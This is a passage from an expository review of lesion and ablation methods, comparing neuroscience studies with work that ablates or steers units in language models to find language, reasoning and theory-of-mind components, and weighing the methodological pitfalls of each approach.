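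Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while almost as many transistors could be lesioned individually with no effect. Lesioning any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of 186 stopped only one. A brain mapper might conclude that a transistor in the last group was specialised for one game, such as Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion "grossly misleading", because transistors form simple parts such as adders, which many programs use. The lesion results are correct, but they show only that one game did not start while one transistor was stuck, not what the transistor does or which other games would fail without it.

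The type of lesion may also have inflated the count, because holding a transistor on is more like stimulating it than removing it. Some of the 1,560 transistors may have stopped the games only because they were stuck on, like unit A in the toy system.

Recordings from the chip were misleading too. Some transistors switched on most often when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond best to a particular stimulus. Yet none of the five example transistors in the paper had a direct role in setting that brightness. The correlation probably arose because both the picture and the chip's activity changed from one stage of the game to the next.

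Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs from a brain and has far less redundancy, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a more complicated system. They suggest that lesions would reveal more if the chip repeated a single operation, such as addition, instead of starting a whole game. Surgeons have a similar problem with picture naming, because it also combines several abilities.

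### Quiet units that matter

Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, compared activity with causal contribution in a network of 36 units. The network had learned to continue an irregular time series. Its output was a weighted sum of the units' activity:

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *x* is a unit's activity and *w* is its weight. In an invented example, a unit with an activity of 0.005 and a weight of 200 adds 1 to the output, while a unit with an activity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.005. A recording would make the second unit look far more important.

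In one such case in the real network, a unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, but the unit contributed heavily to the output. Weights explained only part of this, because the units also influenced one another. When their activity rose, some units' contributions rose and others' fell. Training had adjusted only the output weights and left the connections between units random, so the gap between activity and contribution may be smaller in networks that learn all their connections.

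### Lesions in combination

Fakhar and colleagues measured each unit's contribution with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result fairly. In principle, the researcher starts with every unit removed, adds them back one at a time, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the change each unit makes.

In the toy system max(A, C) with *x* = 1, adding B never changes the output. Whichever of A and C is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each is added before the other in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, while B has a value of 0. Shapley values can therefore distinguish a backup unit from an unused one, which removing one unit at a time cannot do.

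However, these values do not show whether two units back each other up or must work together. In min(A, C), where both units must be on, A and C also have a value of 0.5 each. To distinguish the two cases, researchers can take the joint contribution of A and C and subtract what each contributes when the other is missing.

| | max(A, C) | min(A, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
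| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction between A and C | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied single and combined lesions to a small network that played Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing the neuron they labelled 0 had little effect on the score. But cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut, even though removing the neuron also removes this connection.

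Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing, and its connection to itself normally keeps its activity low. Without that connection, a signal from one of the input neurons makes it so active that the network stops moving and shooting. Removing the whole neuron avoids the problem, and so does cutting both the self-connection and the connection from that input. Neuroscientists have seen similar effects in cats and humans, where a second lesion partly or fully reverses the deficit from the first. A deficit after a lesion can therefore come from activity that the missing part used to restrain.

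Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, and Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give a biased ranking. But by this report's definition, the single lesion correctly shows that neuron 0 isn't necessary, since the network can still play when only that neuron is removed. The Shapley value doesn't measure necessity in this sense because it averages over many heavily damaged versions of the network.

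It also takes a lot of computation. A system with *N* components has 2^*N* possible combinations of lesions, so researchers usually test only a sample. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orders. In a language model with 131,072 units, the same number of orders would require about 131 million tests, each on many examples.

### Finding language units with a neuroscientist's test

Researchers who study language models usually select a small set of components and ablate them together. One way to select them comes from brain scanning. Neuroscientists use a *localizer* to find the language areas in a particular person's brain. The person reads sentences and lists of non-words, and the areas that respond more to sentences count as language areas.

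AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long. They recorded the output of every layer. In Llama-3-8B this gives 32 layers × 4,096 values, or 131,072 units. They ranked the units by

*t* = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(variance for sentences / 240 + variance for non-words / 240)

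They then ablated the top-ranked units in ten models and tested the models on three sets of language tasks. Ablating 0.125 percent of units, about 164 in a model the size of Llama-3-8B, lowered performance with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. The paper shows outputs from five models, which could no longer complete "The quick brown fox" after losing the top 1 percent of units and produced nonsense, but still produced a normal sentence after random ablations.

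Hanna and colleagues doubt that these units form a language network. Some units in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing those values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. A method that looks for large differences in activity is likely to select such units. Setting them to zero could damage everything the model does, and a comparison with random units would not reveal this because a random set would contain few of them.

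Ranking by *t* offers some protection because it accounts for variability. Suppose a large unit averages 100 for sentences and 90 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 40. Its *t* is about 2.7. A small unit that averages 1.0 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a *t* of about 11 and ranks higher. However, a large unit with a consistent difference would still rank at the top. A better control would ablate random units with equally large values.

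The ablations also don't show that the units serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units cannot understand any instructions, so it fails at every task given in words. In contrast, people with damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and work out what other people are thinking.

Researchers have also used activity to select units for narrower functions. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating key neurons for a part of speech in Llama-3 changed 22 percent of noun tags and 59 percent of adjective tags. Ablating random neurons changed less than 5 percent of tags. Random neurons are again a weak control, since they do not rule out the possibility that ablating the key neurons damaged the model more generally.

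### Mixed results for social and mathematical reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also borrowed localizers for two other brain networks. One finds areas that respond to mental effort by contrasting hard with easy arithmetic. The other targets *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, by contrasting ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. Ablating the selected units caused the expected deficits in mathematics in three of ten models and in theory of mind in four of ten.

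Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the test with 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They set the 1 percent of units that the localizer ranked highest to zero, and compared the damage with that from zeroing random units or the 1 percent with the lowest activity. On all six sets of test questions, zeroing the top units did no significantly greater harm than zeroing the controls. On one set of mathematics problems, zeroing the least active units did significantly more harm than zeroing the top units or random ones. Zeroing units from the arithmetic localizer also impaired performance on theory-of-mind tasks more than zeroing units from the theory-of-mind localizer did.

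These results are strong evidence against using those localizers to find necessary units, but they don't rule out activity-based selection in general. Ten stories per condition is very few for ranking more than 100,000 units. Even if no unit truly distinguished the two kinds of story, some would differ by chance, and those would make up the top 1 percent. The control units may also have been active. Activations can be negative, so if "lowest" meant "most negative", the control set would have included units with large negative values.

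Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, addressed both problems. They wrote localizers with 1,400 items in total, covering false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral judgements. Their control units were those with the smallest absolute difference between conditions. Across 20 models, ablating the selected units reduced theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model, only 0.06 more than ablating the controls, so about three-quarters of the loss also occurred when they ablated the least selective units.

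Only three of the eight localizer versions produced a clear difference from the controls. In further tests, the ablations impaired the models' ability to track objects in a story about as much as their theory of mind. A larger set of items appears to help, but the selected units may support a more general ability that theory-of-mind tasks also depend on.

### Selecting neurons by their estimated effect

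In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected neurons differently and got much clearer results. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron affected the model's answer, and selected the top 0.1 percent for each task.

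They then replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values from the other question in the pair and measured accuracy on the remaining 45 tasks. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on tasks from the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks from other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss in other domains |
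|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Social reasoning shows the smallest loss. The overall loss of 25.9 points is higher than the simple average of the four domains, 19.1 points, probably because formal reasoning contributes more pairs of tasks.

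Han and colleagues found that models without their language neurons made grammatical errors but could largely still reason. This is closer to the human pattern than the collapse AlKhamissi and colleagues observed. However, Han and colleagues ablated fewer components and selected them using specific grammatical contrasts instead of the difference between sentences and non-words.

Shared vocabulary could also make tasks in one domain appear to rely on the same neurons. For example, social questions mention people and feelings, and physical ones mention objects and materials. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2, which could represent such words but failed the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Vocabulary alone is therefore unlikely to explain the finer divisions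 in the larger models.

### Does the selection method explain the difference?

The contrast between these results and those of Jamaa and colleagues suggests that researchers should select components by estimated effect rather than activity, but the two studies also differed in many other ways.

| | Jamaa and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for selection | activity | estimated effect on the answer |
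| Components | outputs of whole layers | neurons within layers |
| Share ablated | 1% | 0.1% |
| Replacement | zero | value from the paired question |
| Model size | 3 to 90 billion parameters | 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Tests | separate sets of questions | other tasks in the same battery |

The type of ablation is probably not the main reason, because Han and colleagues found similar results whether they replaced the neurons' activations with zero or with an average. Model size is not an obvious explanation either, since the size ranges overlap considerably.

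The choice of test tasks may matter more. In the study by Han and colleagues, some tasks in the same domain were closely related, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, so neurons selected for one would naturally matter for another. Jamaa and colleagues selected units using simple additions and subtractions, then tested them on algebra, geometry and statistics problems. Their localizer could have found units that mattered for arithmetic but not for most of the test.

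Selecting neurons by estimated effect also has a built-in advantage, because it picks neurons whose replacement is estimated to change the answer, and the ablation then makes the same kind of replacement. A large effect on the task used for selection would therefore be unsurprising. Effects on other tasks are better evidence, but neither study compared both selection methods on the same models and tasks.

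### Two rankings in the same models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ranked neurons in 17 models for Chinese and English by activation × gradient, which estimates how much a model's predictions would change if a neuron's activation were zero. They then ablated the top neurons for each language and measured how much worse the models became at predicting the next word.

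Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. This suggested that the models had specialised neurons for Chinese but often not for English.

When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by activity instead, the Chinese and English effects were each significant in seven of the nine models they tested both ways. They say that the asymmetry flips, but by these counts it disappears. Either way, the conclusion about which language has specialised neurons depends on the ranking. Each test used only 12 sentences per language.

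This is better evidence that the selection method matters than the contrast between Han's study and Jamaa's, because the models and languages stayed the same. It does not show that activity is always the worse guide, since ranking by activity found more English effects. With the first ranking, when the two ablations were considered together, each did more harm to its own language than to the other in all 17 models.

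The audit also found that the way neurons are selected can distort results even without ablation. When Wu and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily as a number increased, they found only those. A more flexible search also found neurons that responded most to a particular number, such as 18. Biologists have reported similar neurons in brains, so the first search could have led to a false contrast between brains and models.

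### How hard to push

Wu and colleagues also tested whether larger models are easier to steer. They added directions for concepts such as Paris to the models' activations and measured how much more likely related words became. In a simple version of the experiment on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect appeared to grow steadily with size.

The simple version steered every model with the same raw strength, which ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the length of the activation it was added to, with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction of that length. They also chose the best layer and strength on one set of concepts and tested them on others. Steering still worked at every model size, but the trend with size was no longer statistically significant. The effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence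 interval −0.11 to 0.73).

The original trend depended on three choices: using the raw strength, fixing the layer and strength, and measuring only the first word of the answer. Correcting the strength made the trend disappear. When the researchers changed only the measure, the trend was no longer clear either, with an estimated slope of 0.22 and an interval of −0.02 to 0.62. That interval only just includes zero, so the trend may still exist but be too uncertain to detect. The study gives good reason to distrust the original trend, but it does not show that steerability is the same at every size.

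Pushing a language model too strongly towards a concept ruins its text. With a moderate push towards Paris, Llama-3.1-8B added a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower to a short story, but with a stronger push it only repeated words such as "Parisian" and "France". Clinicians deal with a similar problem in brain stimulation by adjusting the current for each patient.

A component that responds strongly to a concept may still be a poor target for steering the model. When Wu and colleagues fixed the activation of the single neuron most selective for a concept, the output got worse but did not shift toward that concept. A direction spread across many neurons did steer the model. The single neuron resembles the left-sided face sites in Rangarajan and colleagues' patients, which responded strongly to faces, though stimulating them did not change how faces looked to the patients.

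### The parts an ablation leaves out

Hanna and colleagues point out that a researcher can harm performance without ablating every component the task needs. If the output is min(A, C), for example, removing A is enough to break it, so a researcher who stopped there would not learn that C is also necessary.

They therefore searched for circuits, which must be able to perform a task when the researcher ablates everything else. They built a circuit for each of ten tasks in five models, adding connections until the circuit recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance. The tasks included grammatical ones, such as matching a verb to its subject, and others that required facts or reasoning. They measured the overlap between two circuits as

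overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The median overlap was 0.15 between two grammatical tasks and 0.11 between a grammatical task and one of the others, so by this measure the models had no single language network. The circuits' performance gave more support for such a network, because a circuit for one grammatical task did better on other grammatical tasks than on tasks that required facts or reasoning. Different connections may therefore serve similar functions.

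Other researchers have found more overlap. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports shared units for several kinds of grammatical agreement. Han and colleagues found that the top neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. The results may differ partly because Hanna and colleagues compared connections between attention heads and whole layers, while Han and colleagues compared individual neurons in much larger models.

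Circuits can also leave out components. In max(A, C), a circuit containing only A performs perfectly when everything else is ablated, so the search could stop before finding C.
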